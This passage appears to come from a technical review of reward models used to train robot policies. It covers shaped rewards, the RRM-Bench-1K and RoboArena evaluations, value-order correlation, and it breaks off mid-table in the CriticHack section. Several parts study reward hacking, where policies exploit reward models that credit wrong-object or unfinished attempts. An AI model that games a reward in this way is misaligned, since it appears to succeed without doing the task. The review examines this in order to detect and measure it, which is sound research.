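The researchers used 180 real attempts at stacking blocks, folding clothes and clearing a desk to test the effect of extra cameras. The attempts were split evenly between successes, partial successes and failures. The 8-billion-parameter GRM classified 167 correctly with several cameras and 151 with one. GPT-5 also classified 151 correctly. GRM's training data included recordings from the researchers' own robots, some of which showed folding, so the test mostly covers situations similar to those in training. Extra cameras have a different effect on natural failures, which the next section covers.

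### The shaped reward and its guarantee

The obvious reward is the change in progress, q − p. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, so the discounted total depends on the robot's progress at every future step. A robot that stops at 0.9 therefore gets almost as much reward as one that finishes. If a failed attempt to finish would permanently reset progress to 0, trying is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 90% of the time.

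Tan and colleagues use potential-based shaping, a standard remedy:

r = r_done + γq − p

Here r_done is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.98, staying at a progress score of 0.9 now reduces the reward by 0.018 per step. Over a long attempt, the progress terms cancel except for the starting value, whatever the robot does. The best policy is therefore the same as with r_done alone, and the progress scores only help the robot find it sooner.

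On real robots, however, a task counts as complete once the GRM's own progress estimate reaches 0.95. If the GRM gives 0.96 to a block resting crookedly on its pegs, the best policy under this reward may be to leave the block there. The guarantee therefore doesn't prevent reward hacking, though it does prevent the robot from gaining reward by lingering near the goal. The proof also assumes that progress depends only on the current state, while the chained estimate depends on earlier estimates too.

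### Results in simulation and on real robots

The table compares reinforcement learning using the GRM, reinforcement learning using only a success reward, and imitation of 50 demonstrations. "Attempts needed" is the number of attempts taken to reach 80% of the final success rate.

| Training | Simulation, 10 tasks | Attempts needed | Real robots, 8 tasks | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 31.5% | – | 9.8% | – |
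| Success reward only | 79.9% | 560 | 68.0% | 183 |
| GRM | 81.0% | 395 | 95.2% | 150 |

In simulation, the GRM mainly made learning faster. On real robots, it also raised the final success rate by 27 points, after the researchers fine-tuned it on one demonstration of each task.

They ran the ablations on three real tasks:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 85.0% |
| Chained hops only | 70.0% |
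| Comparison with the start only | 65.7% |
| Comparison with the goal only | 62.5% |
| No fine-tuning on a demonstration | 63.2% |
| No potential-based shaping | 41.3% |

The 85.0% can't come from the same runs as the 95.2%, because the other five tasks would then need to average more than 100%. Still, the differences are large enough to suggest that every component helps. The result most relevant to distribution shift is the one without fine-tuning. Without it, the GRM sometimes rewarded poor actions and penalised good ones on unfamiliar tasks, and success fell by 22 points.

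Tan and colleagues also changed the objects, layout or background after training, on three tasks with 20 trials each:

| Policy | Original | New objects | New layout | New background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 20/60 | 12/60 | 6/60 | 9/60 |
| Trained with the GRM | 58/60 | 49/60 | 49/60 | 51/60 |

Robo-Dopamine emphasises that imitation lost 50 to 60% of its original success rate, while the paper's method lost only 8 to 19%, depending on the task. The losses are closer in percentage points: 13 to 23 for imitation and 12 to 15 for the paper's method. More importantly, the experiment tests the finished policy, not the GRM's scores in the changed scenes. It also does not include a policy trained on the success reward alone, so the robustness may come from reinforcement learning in general.

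In one recorded attempt, a person moved the target board as the robot approached. The GRM's progress estimate fell sharply when the robot missed and rose again as the robot recovered.

### Version 2.0: history and edited images

Two images may not show how many times a robot has already repeated a motion. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds grids of nine frames from before the first image and from between the two images. During an attempt, these frames come from the robot's own recording so far.

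The researchers also wanted the model to distinguish failures from harmless changes. They had Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, an image editor, alter frames from successful recordings in eight ways:

| Task failures | Harmless changes |
|---|---|
| The robot handles the wrong object | Something partly blocks the view |
| The gripper is empty | The background changes |
| The gripper doesn't release the object | Clutter appears or disappears |
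| Another object replaces the target | Other objects change colour |

A harmless edit keeps the original frame's progress value, and a failed version gets the negative of that value. If the original is at 0.6, the failed version is at −0.6. Progress now runs from −1 to 1, so the hop from the original to the failure is the change of −1.2 divided by 1.6, the distance from 0.6 to −1, which gives −0.75. The hop back is +0.75, and the hop between the original and a harmless edit is 0. These labels don't measure how serious a failure is. A robot at 0.9 that only needs to open its gripper gets −0.9, while one that misses the object at 0.3 gets −0.3.

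Training uses 400,000 pairs, split equally between two stages. The first stage draws from the largest 40% of hops of each type to teach broad differences, such as success versus failure. The second is three-quarters small or zero hops and one-quarter large ones, so that the model learns finer distinctions without forgetting the broad ones.

### What each addition contributed

Xu and colleagues trained policies with and without each of the first two additions. They used three tasks in the RoboTwin simulator and one real task, in which a robot inserts the same block four times in a row.

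| Reward | RoboTwin success | Insertions out of 80 | Full sequences out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success reward only | 85.8% | 48 | 8 |
| Neither addition | 72.2% | 46 | 7 |
| History | 75.1% | 67 | 13 |
| Edited images | 80.6% | 50 | 9 |
| Both | 86.8% | 71 | 15 |

The policies with only a success reward trained for 1,000 epochs in simulation and 300 attempts on the real robot, compared with 300 epochs and 200 attempts for the full model. Matching them with less training is therefore a good result for the full model.

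History added 21 insertions whether or not the model had trained on edited images. The task favours history because the same views recur at different stages. Training on edited images added 8 to 12 points in simulation but only four insertions out of 80 on the real robot, which could easily be chance. The researchers trained each version once, so even the larger differences are uncertain.

It is unclear whether the shaping guarantee held in the simulation runs, which used GRPO with γ = 1. The guarantee requires progress to count as zero once an attempt ends. The progress terms in every attempt would then add up to zero and couldn't affect a comparison of whole attempts. But the reward models clearly did affect the results. The runs may have counted final progress, which would break the guarantee, or assigned credit to shorter parts of an attempt.

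The remaining ablations measured value-order correlation (VOC), averaged over five types of test:

| Comparison | VOC |
|---|---|
| Full model, without and with history frames | 0.967, 0.986 |
| Earlier GRM retrained without edited images, then with them and general visual questions | 0.962, 0.977 |
| New model without and with general visual questions | 0.974, 0.977 |
| Grids of 1, 4, 9 and 16 frames, in a separate test | 0.972, 0.987, 0.993, 0.988 |
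| Same pairs shuffled, large hops first, large hops first with some repeated later | 0.9858, 0.9866, 0.9872 |

The curriculum's gains are about 0.001, too small to interpret from single training runs, and the researchers did not test whether the curriculum improves a policy. The history frames may raise VOC simply by making elapsed time easier to infer.

### Can edited images stand in for real shifts?

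On the harmless edits, history frames raised VOC from 0.906 to 0.958. But the history came from the matching successful recording, up to the same point as the edited image, so the model could estimate progress from the unedited frames alone. A robot in an altered scene has no such recording. Without history, the new model scored 0.906 on these edits, below the earlier GRM's 0.939.

A strength of the training data is that the same editor makes both the failures and the harmless changes, so the model can't identify failures just by detecting that an image was edited. It might still learn traces specific to certain edits, such as an unnatural boundary around an inserted object. Liang and colleagues warn in their survey that models trained on artificial failures can learn such artefacts instead of the failures themselves.

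The edits also cover a narrow range of cases. Failure edits apply only to grasping and placing, so opening, closing, switching and pushing get only harmless edits. Because the editor must leave the robot's pose unchanged, an edited failure follows the path of a successful attempt with one thing altered, whereas a real robot that drops a cup may knock something over or reach somewhere new. The edits don't include new camera angles or new robot bodies.

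The policy experiments don't fill this gap, because they didn't test the altered backgrounds, clutter or colours shown in the edits. One list of sources for the edits includes RoboTwin, so some of the gain in simulation may come from familiar scenes. The edited images probably help with the few failures they show, but they are a poor substitute for recordings of failed attempts. In the survey's tests on such recordings, the original 3-billion-parameter GRM detected fewer than half of the losses of progress (see the next section).

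### RARM: matching a reference video

*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) handles unfamiliar input differently, by withholding the reward when its model can't match the robot's behaviour to a successful example. The model compares pairs of five-frame clips. It learned from ordinary videos of people, animals and vehicles to score a pair high if both clips come from the same part of a video, and low if one comes from elsewhere or is played backwards. It needs no robot data for training, but needs one successful recording of each new task.

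To score an attempt, RARM compares the robot's latest clip with every clip in the reference and finds the best match. If that match is 60% of the way through the reference, the estimated progress is 0.6. The robot can therefore move faster or slower than the reference.

The gate checks whether the match is good enough. Some clips attract high scores from almost everything, so each reference clip j has its own threshold:

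threshold_j = (highest score of clip j against clips in the reference) − 0.5

Suppose the highest score for the clip at 0.6 is 4.0, so its threshold is 3.5. A match of 3.7 passes, and the robot gets a reward of 1 if its previous best progress was below 0.6. A match of 3.2 fails, so progress stays the same and the reward is 0.

### What the gate gains and what it misses

Yang and colleagues compared one successful and one failed attempt at folding cloth. Under each model, an attempt earned one point each time the model's progress estimate exceeded its previous maximum. Under RARM with the gate, the failed attempt earned half as much as the successful one. Without the gate, it earned about 1.89 times as much. Under Robo-Dopamine, it earned 0.84 times as much, but this scoring rule ignores Robo-Dopamine's negative hops. These ratios come from only one pair of attempts, so they illustrate what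 the gate does but don't establish a typical effect.

The policy-training results are stronger evidence for the whole method. On four real tasks, policies trained with RARM for 90 attempts succeeded in 102 of 120 trials, compared with 64 for a success reward alone and 54 for Robometer. On cloth folding, RARM succeeded in 25 of 30 trials, the success reward alone in 7 and Robometer in 9.

On long simulated tasks, the researchers also pushed the robot's arm off course:

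| Reward model | No push | 5 cm | 10 cm | 20 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARM | 95.6% | 90.9% | 78.9% | 48.2% |
| Robometer | 48.8% | 40.5% | 34.7% | 23.7% |
| Robo-Dopamine | 36.7% | 31.9% | 23.2% | 15.1% |

RARM's policies were much better throughout, but a 20 cm push roughly halved the success of both RARM's and Robometer's policies. RARM's advantage therefore comes mostly from better learning before the push. It's unclear whether Robo-Dopamine had its usual fine-tuning on a demonstration.

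RARM tolerates some changes in appearance. Its progress estimates for a successful folding attempt stayed close to a straight line after the researchers added glare, a green tint, a black box or a tilted perspective. In one simulated task, policies also learned about as well when the reference showed a different object or came from a video generator. These tests don't show whether the gate still rejects failures when the appearance changes.

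The gate can reject real progress. Policies learned less well when the researchers removed it, and also when they made it so strict that progress rarely updated. They don't report how much correct progress the gate rejects at its normal setting. A robot that completes the steps in another valid order may match the reference poorly and earn little reward. Withholding reward can discourage a good but unfamiliar solution, as can the zeros that Reward as an Agent gives to unclear clips.

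A false match that passes the gate also causes missed progress. If RARM wrongly places the robot at 0.9, the robot earns no reward until it gets past that point, because the estimate never goes down. Repeated motions make this more likely, since the first of four insertions looks much like the last, and Yang and colleagues list such tasks as a limitation. The share of clips that the gate rejects in successful attempts, including attempts that take a different route from the reference, would be a useful measure of how much progress the gate misses.

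## RoboArena and RRM-Bench-1K: testing reward models on real robot failures

Many of the failures used to train and test robot reward models are synthetic, made by reversing, cutting or editing recordings of successes. RoboArena, a shared evaluation of robot policies, and RRM-Bench-1K contain failures that robot policies produced on their own. Tian and colleagues used human ratings from RoboArena to test three reward models, ReWiND, GVL and Robo-Dopamine. Liang and colleagues built RRM-Bench-1K, which labels when a robot makes and loses progress, and tested 27 reward models on it.

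### Ratings from seven universities

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch et al., 2025) describes a network of evaluators at seven universities who all use the same setup, a Franka arm with a wrist camera and at least one external camera. An evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction and runs two unidentified policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions. The evaluator then scores each attempt from 0 to 100, picks the better policy and explains the choice in writing.

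The score is proportional to the most progress the policy made at any point, so a robot that puts a can in a box and then knocks it out could still score close to 100. The score doesn't explicitly include safety or care, but evaluators can consider them when they choose the better policy.

Tian and colleagues took 723 tasks with two to six attempts each and ranked the attempts by these human scores. To rank the same attempts with a reward model, they summed its rewards over all the frames of each attempt. They then measured pairwise accuracy on attempts with different human scores.

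### Reversed videos and shuffled frames

*ReWiND*, by Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), is a small network on top of frozen image and text encoders. To make a failure from a successful recording of T frames, they pick a random frame i, keep the video up to that point, and then add some of the preceding frames in reverse order. The label rises to i/T, then falls to (i − t)/T at frame t of the reversed part. If T is 100, i is 60 and the reversed part has 20 frames, the label rises to 0.60 and then falls to 0.40. If the robot has just grasped a cup at frame 60, the reversed part looks like the robot losing its grip and backing away.

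A recording paired with the wrong instruction gets a label of 0 at every frame. Tian and colleagues give a simplified loss for ReWiND that has only this zero target and leaves out the falling labels.

Training on reversed videos helped ReWiND score other kinds of failure. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simulator on 17 tasks that were new to the reward model, using failures, near-successes and successes from policies at different stages of training. The rank correlation between ReWiND's scores and the correct order was 0.82 with reversed videos in training and 0.56 without them.

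GVL (Generative Value Learning) needs no training. It prompts a general VLM to estimate the percentage of the task completed at each frame. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) found that when they gave the VLM the frames in order, it tended to return steadily rising percentages however well the robot did. They therefore shuffle every frame except the first. The first stays in place because many recordings look just as plausible backwards, and without a known start the VLM couldn't distinguish a drawer opening from a drawer closing.

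Even when frames are shuffled, a model can still infer a frame's position from what it shows. In a video of pouring, a frame with the cup tilted further probably comes later, whether the nuts land on the plate or beside it. This may be why GVL was one of the two models whose scores kept rising through the spill described in the first section.

### Less agreement on harder tasks

Tian and colleagues ran GVL with GPT-5. They trained ReWiND on Open X-Embodiment, the large collection of mostly successful recordings, and used the 8-billion-parameter Robo-Dopamine without fine-tuning it on the new tasks. The three models reached accuracies of 0.72 to 0.77 on picking and placing, which accounts for 427 of the 723 tasks. Accuracy fell to the low or middle 0.60s on reorienting objects and on pouring. Accuracy on tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard, was 0.52 to 0.62, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

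The researchers attribute this to a lack of failures in the training data. They say the models reward whatever looks like progress and miss the details that make people reject an attempt. In one recording from their lab, a two-armed robot has to put a lid on the table without touching a bowl. The lid hits the bowl, but all three models still give high rewards.

That recording illustrates the problem, but the accuracy figures aren't enough to show that the models over-reward unsafe or careless behaviour. They are based on human scores of progress, and a model can get a pair wrong either by underrating the better attempt or by overrating the worse one.

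The fall in accuracy may have other causes. If most attempts at tool use fail, many pairs will have close scores, such as 10 and 20 out of 100, and a second person might disagree with the evaluator too. The paper doesn't report how often people agree with each other, which would show how much of the drop this explains. There are only 47 tool-use tasks, so differences between the models on them may be noise.

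Adding up rewards can also distort the ranking. RoboArena's attempts end when the task is complete or time runs out. Suppose a successful attempt lasts 20 frames and its score rises evenly to 1, for a total of 10.5. A failed attempt that stays at 0.3 for 60 frames totals 18 and ranks higher. Sampling the same number of frames from every attempt would prevent this, but Tian and colleagues don't mention doing so.

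ReWiND was probably also at a disadvantage, because its developers designed it to learn from a few demonstrations in the setting where it will be used. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on Open X-Embodiment alone, its rank correlation on policy attempts fell from 0.82 to 0.18. In that test the model had to go from real videos to a simulator, so the loss on RoboArena is likely smaller. Robo-Dopamine also worked much better after its developers fine-tuned it on one demonstration of each task. The RoboArena results are therefore good evidence that these models are unreliable on hard tasks without data from the setting where they are used, but weaker evidence of how they would perform with it.

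### Adding failures to the prompt

To test whether examples of failure help, Tian and colleagues added three kinds of information to GVL's prompt, one after another:

- short descriptions of common failures at the task, which a language model condensed from the evaluators' comments
- frames from real failed attempts
- a score for each frame of a failed attempt

RoboArena has no scores for individual frames, so the researchers made their own. They had GVL score each pair of attempts ten times and kept the scores whose totals ranked the pair the same way the evaluator had. They then used the worse attempt's scores as the example.

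The descriptions made little difference. Adding frames raised accuracy by about 8% on pick-and-place and push-pull tasks, where failures tend to be obvious, such as a missed grasp. On pouring and tool use, only the frame-by-frame scores improved accuracy, by about 10%. In one video of a robot dropping a whiteboard wiper, GVL's scores fell sharply at the drop only when its prompt included frame-by-frame scores.

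The authors conclude that robotics groups should keep and publish recordings of failures. That seems right, but this experiment supports it less than it may appear to. Ma and colleagues had already found that GVL improves when its prompt includes other scored videos, even videos of people doing different tasks. Without a run that adds the same number of successful examples, it's hard to say how much of the gain comes from seeing failures. The examples also came from the same tasks that GVL was tested on, and the frame scores came from RoboArena's test pairs. If GVL had to rank any of the attempts it was shown as examples, part of the gain would be leakage.

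Tian and colleagues also respond to the objection that the real problem is missing evidence, since video doesn't record force or touch, by arguing that people judge these attempts accurately without such data. But RoboArena's evaluators arranged the scenes and ran the robots themselves, so they could presumably see things the cameras missed. RRM-Bench-1K labels what each camera shows, so researchers can use it to study missing evidence separately.

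### How RRM-Bench-1K labels progress

RRM-Bench-1K contains 1,117 videos of learned policies attempting 52 tasks on five kinds of robot, three single-arm and two dual-arm. The recordings come from RoboChallenge, a platform for testing policies on real robots. Many of the videos show the same attempt as another video, but from a different camera or with an instruction that covers only part of the task. Figures elsewhere in the paper imply that the 1,117 videos come from fewer than 220 separate attempts.

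For each task, Liang and colleagues specified what earns credit and what loses it. A robot loses credit for shelving a book if the book later falls off, but keeps credit for a required button press after moving on. Annotators went through each attempt frame by frame and marked completions, failed tries and losses, and a program turned these marks into a score over time. In one attempt, a robot putting books back knocks over the shelf after 19.6 seconds, and the correct score drops to zero.

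The researchers grouped videos into four contrasts, each of which separates the task state from something that usually accompanies it:

| Contrast | Example | What the reward model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Motion without effect | The robot presses a switch that doesn't flip | Score it below an attempt that has the effect |
| Wrong object or place | The robot puts a product in the wrong basket | Score it below an attempt that follows the instruction |
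| Success later undone | The robot shelves a book and then knocks it off | Lower the score when the book falls |
| Hidden evidence | A wrist camera faces a drawer front while the robot puts something inside | Abstain or become less certain |

The benchmark tests many kinds of failure, but it isn't a controlled test of distribution shift. The 27 reward models had different training data, and Liang and colleagues don't compare each model's performance on robots or scenes from its training data with its performance on new ones. A model that misses a dropped object in the benchmark might also miss one in a laboratory that appeared in its training data.

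### Choosing the best attempts

The table shows results for some of the models, each using one camera at a time. Kendall's τ measures how well the final scores order attempts at the same task. F1 on falls measures how well the model detects lost progress from one second to the next. False credit is the share of 34 failed attempts from the first two contrasts that scored at least as high as a typical success at the same task. VLAC-Cut (about 30 billion parameters) and Flora-Rewarder (about 27 billion) are larger models trained to score robots. The clock is a control that returns the elapsed time and ignores the video.

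| Reward model | Value-order correlation | Kendall's τ | F1 on falls | False credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | – |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 | – |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 | 9% |
| Robo-Dopamine, 3B | 0.324 | 0.113 | 0.202 | 56% |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0, 4B | 0.598 | 0.311 | 0.242 | – |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.272 | 50% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.252 | 3% |
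| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.354 | 12% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 | 6% |

Final scores are useful for picking the best attempt at a task. In the 28 tasks where some attempts got further than others, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest score to the most complete attempt in 85% of them, and Flora-Rewarder did so in 75%. A random choice would be right 44% of the time.

Some models' scores are also useful for filtering. Liang and colleagues used each model to select the tenth of attempts with the highest final scores. All of Robometer's selections were complete successes, compared with 93% of RoboReward's, 87% of GPT-6.1 Sol's, and 47% of a random selection. The Robo-Dopamine 2.0 models reached only 50%. These samples are small, so the order of the best models could easily change.

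RoboReward and Robometer can both pick out successes from a mixture of real attempts, even though their training data contained few natural failures from real robots. Developers still have to choose a model carefully, because VLAC-Cut, the best specialised model at detecting falls, scored half of the failed attempts as highly as typical successes (false-credit column).

### Detecting lost progress

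To test step-level scores, Liang and colleagues checked whether the reward models' scores rose or fell with the correct score over one-second intervals. They excluded intervals where the correct score stayed flat. Of the remaining 17,381 intervals, the correct score fell in 1,702 (9.8%).

Recall is the share of real falls that the model detects, and precision is the share of its predicted falls that are real. F1 combines the two:

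F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best specialised model with one camera, VLAC-Cut, had a precision of 0.276 and a recall of 0.268, for an F1 of 0.272. The best general VLM had an F1 of 0.366. A model that predicted a fall every time would have an F1 of 0.18, and five of the 18 specialised models tested this way with one camera scored lower. Overall accuracy is not very useful here, because always predicting a rise would be right 90.2% of the time, more often than any tested model.

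Some of the low scores come from how the test works, because it counts an unchanged score as an error. RoboReward has only five grades and kept the same grade for about three-quarters of the changes. It grades complete attempts, so Liang and colleagues had to run it on 16 successively longer portions of each video and fill in the scores between them. They ran Robometer once on eight frames per video and filled in the gaps the same way, which can smooth over a brief setback in a long recording.

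The causes of the falls matter as well:

| Cause of the fall | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A try at a step fails | 863 | 50.7% |
| The robot drops an object or fails to release it properly | 704 | 41.4% |
| The robot undoes something it had achieved | 66 | 3.9% |
| The robot puts an object in the wrong place | 54 | 3.2% |
| An action is complete but has no effect | 15 | 0.9% |

In about half the cases, the fall depends on a labelling rule. The program gives temporary credit while the robot attempts a step and withdraws it if the attempt fails. A reward model that gives no credit until the step succeeds would be marked wrong on both the rise and the fall, even though its scores would be sensible. The F1 values therefore probably understate how well some models follow the task.

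This explanation doesn't account for the results for other causes. After an object went to the wrong place, general VLMs predicted a fall in progress hardly more often than at any other time. In one video, a robot releases a product into the wrong basket, and Claude Opus 5.5's score rises to full progress. General VLMs did much better with drops, which look like setbacks even to someone who hasn't read the instruction. Specialised models detected wrong placements somewhat more often, but none detected more than half of them.

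Robo-Dopamine 2.0 and Robometer were best at detecting when a robot undid something it had achieved. The 8-billion-parameter version of Robo-Dopamine 2.0 detected 68% of these cases and Robometer 55%, while VLAC-Cut detected 15% and RoboReward none. But all 66 cases come from seven attempts, so a few unusual videos could account for much of the difference.

In the model families with two sizes, the larger model was barely better than the smaller one, if at all. VLAC-Cut may have benefited from training on real failures and recoveries, but it also differs from the other models in many other ways.

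### What a clock scores on value-order correlation

Ma and colleagues introduced value-order correlation (VOC) to evaluate reward models because training a policy with each one on every robot would be impractical. VOC is the rank correlation between a model's scores and the order of the frames, and it ranges from −1 to 1. In a good demonstration, progress rises with time, so a good reward model's scores should too.

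VOC is a reasonable test for GVL because the VLM receives the frames shuffled and has to use the pictures to work out which come later. Most other reward models receive the frames in order, so they can get a high VOC by raising their score a little with every frame, whatever the frames show. The clock does this and gets a VOC of 1.000, higher than any of the reward models. Its F1 on falls is 0 because elapsed time never goes down.

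RoboReward-4B, a real reward model, has the same problem, with a VOC of 0.807 but an F1 on falls of only 0.072. The original Robo-Dopamine has a much lower VOC, 0.324, but a higher F1, 0.202. Liang and colleagues compared all 153 pairs of 18 specialised models, and in 52 pairs the model with the higher VOC had the lower F1. The two measures agreed better among the seven general VLMs, with a rank correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.38 among the specialised models.

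A perfect reward model could have a lower VOC than a score that simply rises with elapsed time. If a robot drops a block, picks it up again and finishes the task, the correct score dips in the middle.

Zhang and colleagues found the same conflict in ReWiND. When they marked the position of every frame instead of only the first, the rank correlation between scores and time on new demonstrations rose from 0.79 to 0.85, but on attempts by policies, the rank correlation with the correct order fell from 0.82 to 0.71. A developer who compared the two versions only on demonstrations would have picked the worse one for training a robot.

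Liang and colleagues examined how 27 reward models tested on RRM-Bench-1K scored 131 attempts in which the robot lost progress or never finished. For 17 of the models, scores on most of these attempts correlated more closely with elapsed time than with the task state. But the typical difference between the two correlations was at most 0.05 for every model, so it would be an exaggeration to say that the models only track elapsed time.

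### Pairs of frames or the whole sequence

The seven general VLMs received two kinds of query. In a pair query, the VLM receives two images taken a second apart and classifies whether the robot is closer to finishing the task or further away in the later one. In a sequence query, it receives the whole video at one frame per second, in order, and returns a completion score from 0 to 100 for every frame. A drop between neighbouring scores counts as a predicted fall.

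| VLM | Pairs: precision, recall, F1 | Sequence: precision, recall, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.326, 0.355, 0.340 | 0.736, 0.244, 0.366 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.264, 0.331, 0.294 | 0.697, 0.237, 0.354 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.287, 0.384, 0.329 | 0.688, 0.196, 0.305 |

With pair queries, GPT-6.1 Sol detected roughly 600 of the 1,702 falls but raised about 1,250 false alarms. With sequence queries, it detected about 415 and raised about 150 false alarms. For all seven VLMs, pair queries gave higher recall and sequence queries gave higher precision.

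A pair query can make a small or misleading change look important, such as when a hand moves back to get a better grip. The rest of the video often explains why the hand moved. However, a sequence query in this test also includes all the later frames, so the VLM has evidence of an upcoming grasp failure that a real-time monitor wouldn't have. The VLM's precision would probably be lower if it received only the frames so far.

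The two queries also allow different answers. A pair query must be answered with a rise or a fall, but neighbouring scores in a sequence can be equal, and the test counts equal scores as errors. The VLMs left their scores unchanged in 16% to 61% of cases, which lowers their recall for both rises and falls. A test of how much the surrounding frames matter would need to allow the same answers in both queries.

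GVL's shuffling no longer seems to be an advantage. Liang and colleagues ran GVL with Gemini 3.8 Flash and got an F1 of 0.240 on falls, compared with 0.305 for an ordinary sequence query to the same VLM. Kendall's τ was 0.271 for GVL and 0.601 for the sequence query. The prompts also differed in wording, because the sequence query tells the VLM not to assume that progress always rises. Newer VLMs may follow that instruction well enough to make shuffling unnecessary.

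None of this tests multi-step evaluation, because the VLM never rechecks its answer under either kind of query. The comparison shows only that the same VLM can detect quite different falls depending on how a developer queries it.

Two of the specialised models do write something before they score. ProcVLM lists the remaining actions, and SOLE-R1 gives its reasoning. When the robot was making progress, ProcVLM wrongly predicted a decline in 34% of cases and SOLE-R1 in 31%, compared with 25% for the typical specialised model. Writing out an analysis therefore doesn't guarantee fewer false alarms, although other weaknesses in these models may explain their higher rates.

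A direct test would use pair queries to find possible falls and then have the same VLM check each one against the frames before and after it. If the check helped, precision would rise well above 0.326 while recall stayed close to 0.355. The test should also include a version that gives the VLM all the same frames at once, since the extra frames might be enough without a separate check.

### Hidden views and abstention

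The annotators labelled each video by whether its camera shows enough to judge the task. The camera shows enough in 715 videos, only part of the evidence in 374, and too little in 28. Liang and colleagues then compared models' scores on good and poor views of the same attempts, using Macro-F1, the average of the F1 for rises and the F1 for falls. Macro-F1 was lower on the poor view for 24 of 26 models, by as much as 0.129.

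In one attempt, a robot successfully put a bottle opener in a drawer. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the attempt a final score of 1.00 from the front camera. From a wrist camera that couldn't see inside the drawer, it gave 0.04, so a developer who had only that score would conclude that the robot had failed.

Extra cameras can recover some of the missing evidence. With pair queries on attempts recorded by three cameras, GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 on falls rose from 0.348 with one view to 0.514 with all three. Giving the VLM all three views together also beat a majority vote over the separate views, so the VLM was combining information from different cameras. With sequence queries, the majority vote worked better.

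Robo-Dopamine also improved with extra cameras, but less than its developers' test on their own robots might suggest. The 3-billion-parameter version detected 40% of falls with one camera and 48% with several, and its F1 rose from 0.202 to 0.242. The F1 of the 4-billion-parameter version 2.0 rose from 0.242 to 0.316. Part of the improvement may come from using the model as intended, because the researchers put the same image in all three of its camera slots in the single-camera test.

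When none of the evidence is visible, a model should abstain, but no interface in the study allows this. In 22 videos, the camera shows nothing that bears on the task. With pair queries, six of the seven VLMs still reported progress in 55% to 99% of these cases. With sequence queries, the VLMs kept their scores nearly constant, which is sensible but counts as an error in the test because the task did advance out of view.

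The VLMs may still be able to recognise missing evidence, but the pair query gave them no way to report it. It told them to choose between a rise and a fall even if the images were ambiguous. Adding a "cannot tell" option would be easy, and the labels for each camera would show whether the VLMs used it when they should. Specialised models would be harder to change, because most of them have learned to return a score for any input. Liang and colleagues mention one model they didn't test, ProgressLM, that can answer "unanswerable", but it does so when a video doesn't match the reference demonstration, not when the camera misses the outcome.

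## CriticHack: training a robot against a fixed reward model

A benchmark such as RRM-Bench-1K uses a fixed set of recordings. During training, the recordings change because the policy produces more of whatever the reward model accepts, including failures it accepts by mistake. Luo and colleagues measured this effect by training robot policies against Robometer and RoboReward.

### An invented example

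Suppose a policy attempts a task many times, and its developer keeps only the attempts that a reward model accepts. All the numbers here are invented.

| Outcome | Share of all attempts | Accepted by the reward model | Share of accepted attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 10% | 95% | 72% |
| Wrong object | 5% | 40% | 15% |
| Other failure | 85% | 2% | 13% |

The reward model accepts 13.2 of every 100 attempts (9.5 successes, 2 wrong-object failures and 1.7 other failures) and classifies 96% of all attempts correctly. A new policy that imitated the accepted attempts perfectly would succeed 72% of the time, up from 10%, but it would also handle the wrong object three times as often.

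An outcome's share is multiplied by its acceptance rate divided by the average acceptance rate. For wrong-object failures, this factor is 40/13.2, or about 3. Their share grows because the reward model accepts them more often than the average attempt, even though it accepts successes far more often.

In a second round, the average acceptance rate is 75%, so the share of wrong-object failures falls to 8%. Further training corrects the problem here only because the reward model accepts successes at a clearly higher rate than wrong-object failures. If it accepted 95% of both, wrong-object failures would reach 30% after one round and 33% after two, and stay there.

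*Large Reward Models* (2026) reports applying this kind of filtering to 60 real attempts at each of four tasks, scoring them and then training policies to imitate the better ones. When the scores came from Qwen3-VL, a general VLM, success fell by 11.6 points on stacking a can on a cube and 28.4 points on opening a drawer, but rose on the other two tasks. With a reward model trained for robotics, success rose on all four. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained on a general VLM's scores earned increasing reward on a nut-assembly task without ever completing it. A developer who measured success would notice both problems, whereas CriticHack tests for damage that can go unnoticed while the success rate rises.

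### Two tasks with a tempting mistake

In the drawer task, a simulated robot must open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot fails the task and pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further. In the stacking task, the robot must put a bright red cube on a wooden block. A second cube, the decoy, is either blue or nearly the same red, and stacking it instead is the wrong-object failure.

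The robots use diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it into a short sequence of actions. In the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned all 252 million weights of the network that refines the noise. Each run had 40 rounds of 126 attempts.

Robometer's reward was its success probability at the last of eight frames. RoboReward's reward was its expected grade, rescaled from 0 to 1. Both models stayed fixed throughout training. The researchers determined the real outcome from the simulator's record of positions and contacts, which the reward models never received.

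As a control, CriticHack trained the same starting policy using true task completion as the reward, with the same algorithm and number of attempts. In the drawer task, this reward is the distance the middle drawer was open at the end, divided by 54 mm. If opening more drawers is enough to make the robot disturb the upper one more often, the control should show the same rise in wrong-object failures.

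### Both outcomes rise on the drawer task

The table shows changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals. Where an interval is slightly asymmetric, the table gives the larger side. The supervised policy had learned only from demonstrations and started at 17.2% success and 14.1% wrong-object failures. The pretrained policy had already trained on scores from both reward models in a different drawer layout, and started at 23.0% success and 16.6% wrong-object failures.

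| Starting policy | Reward | Runs | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
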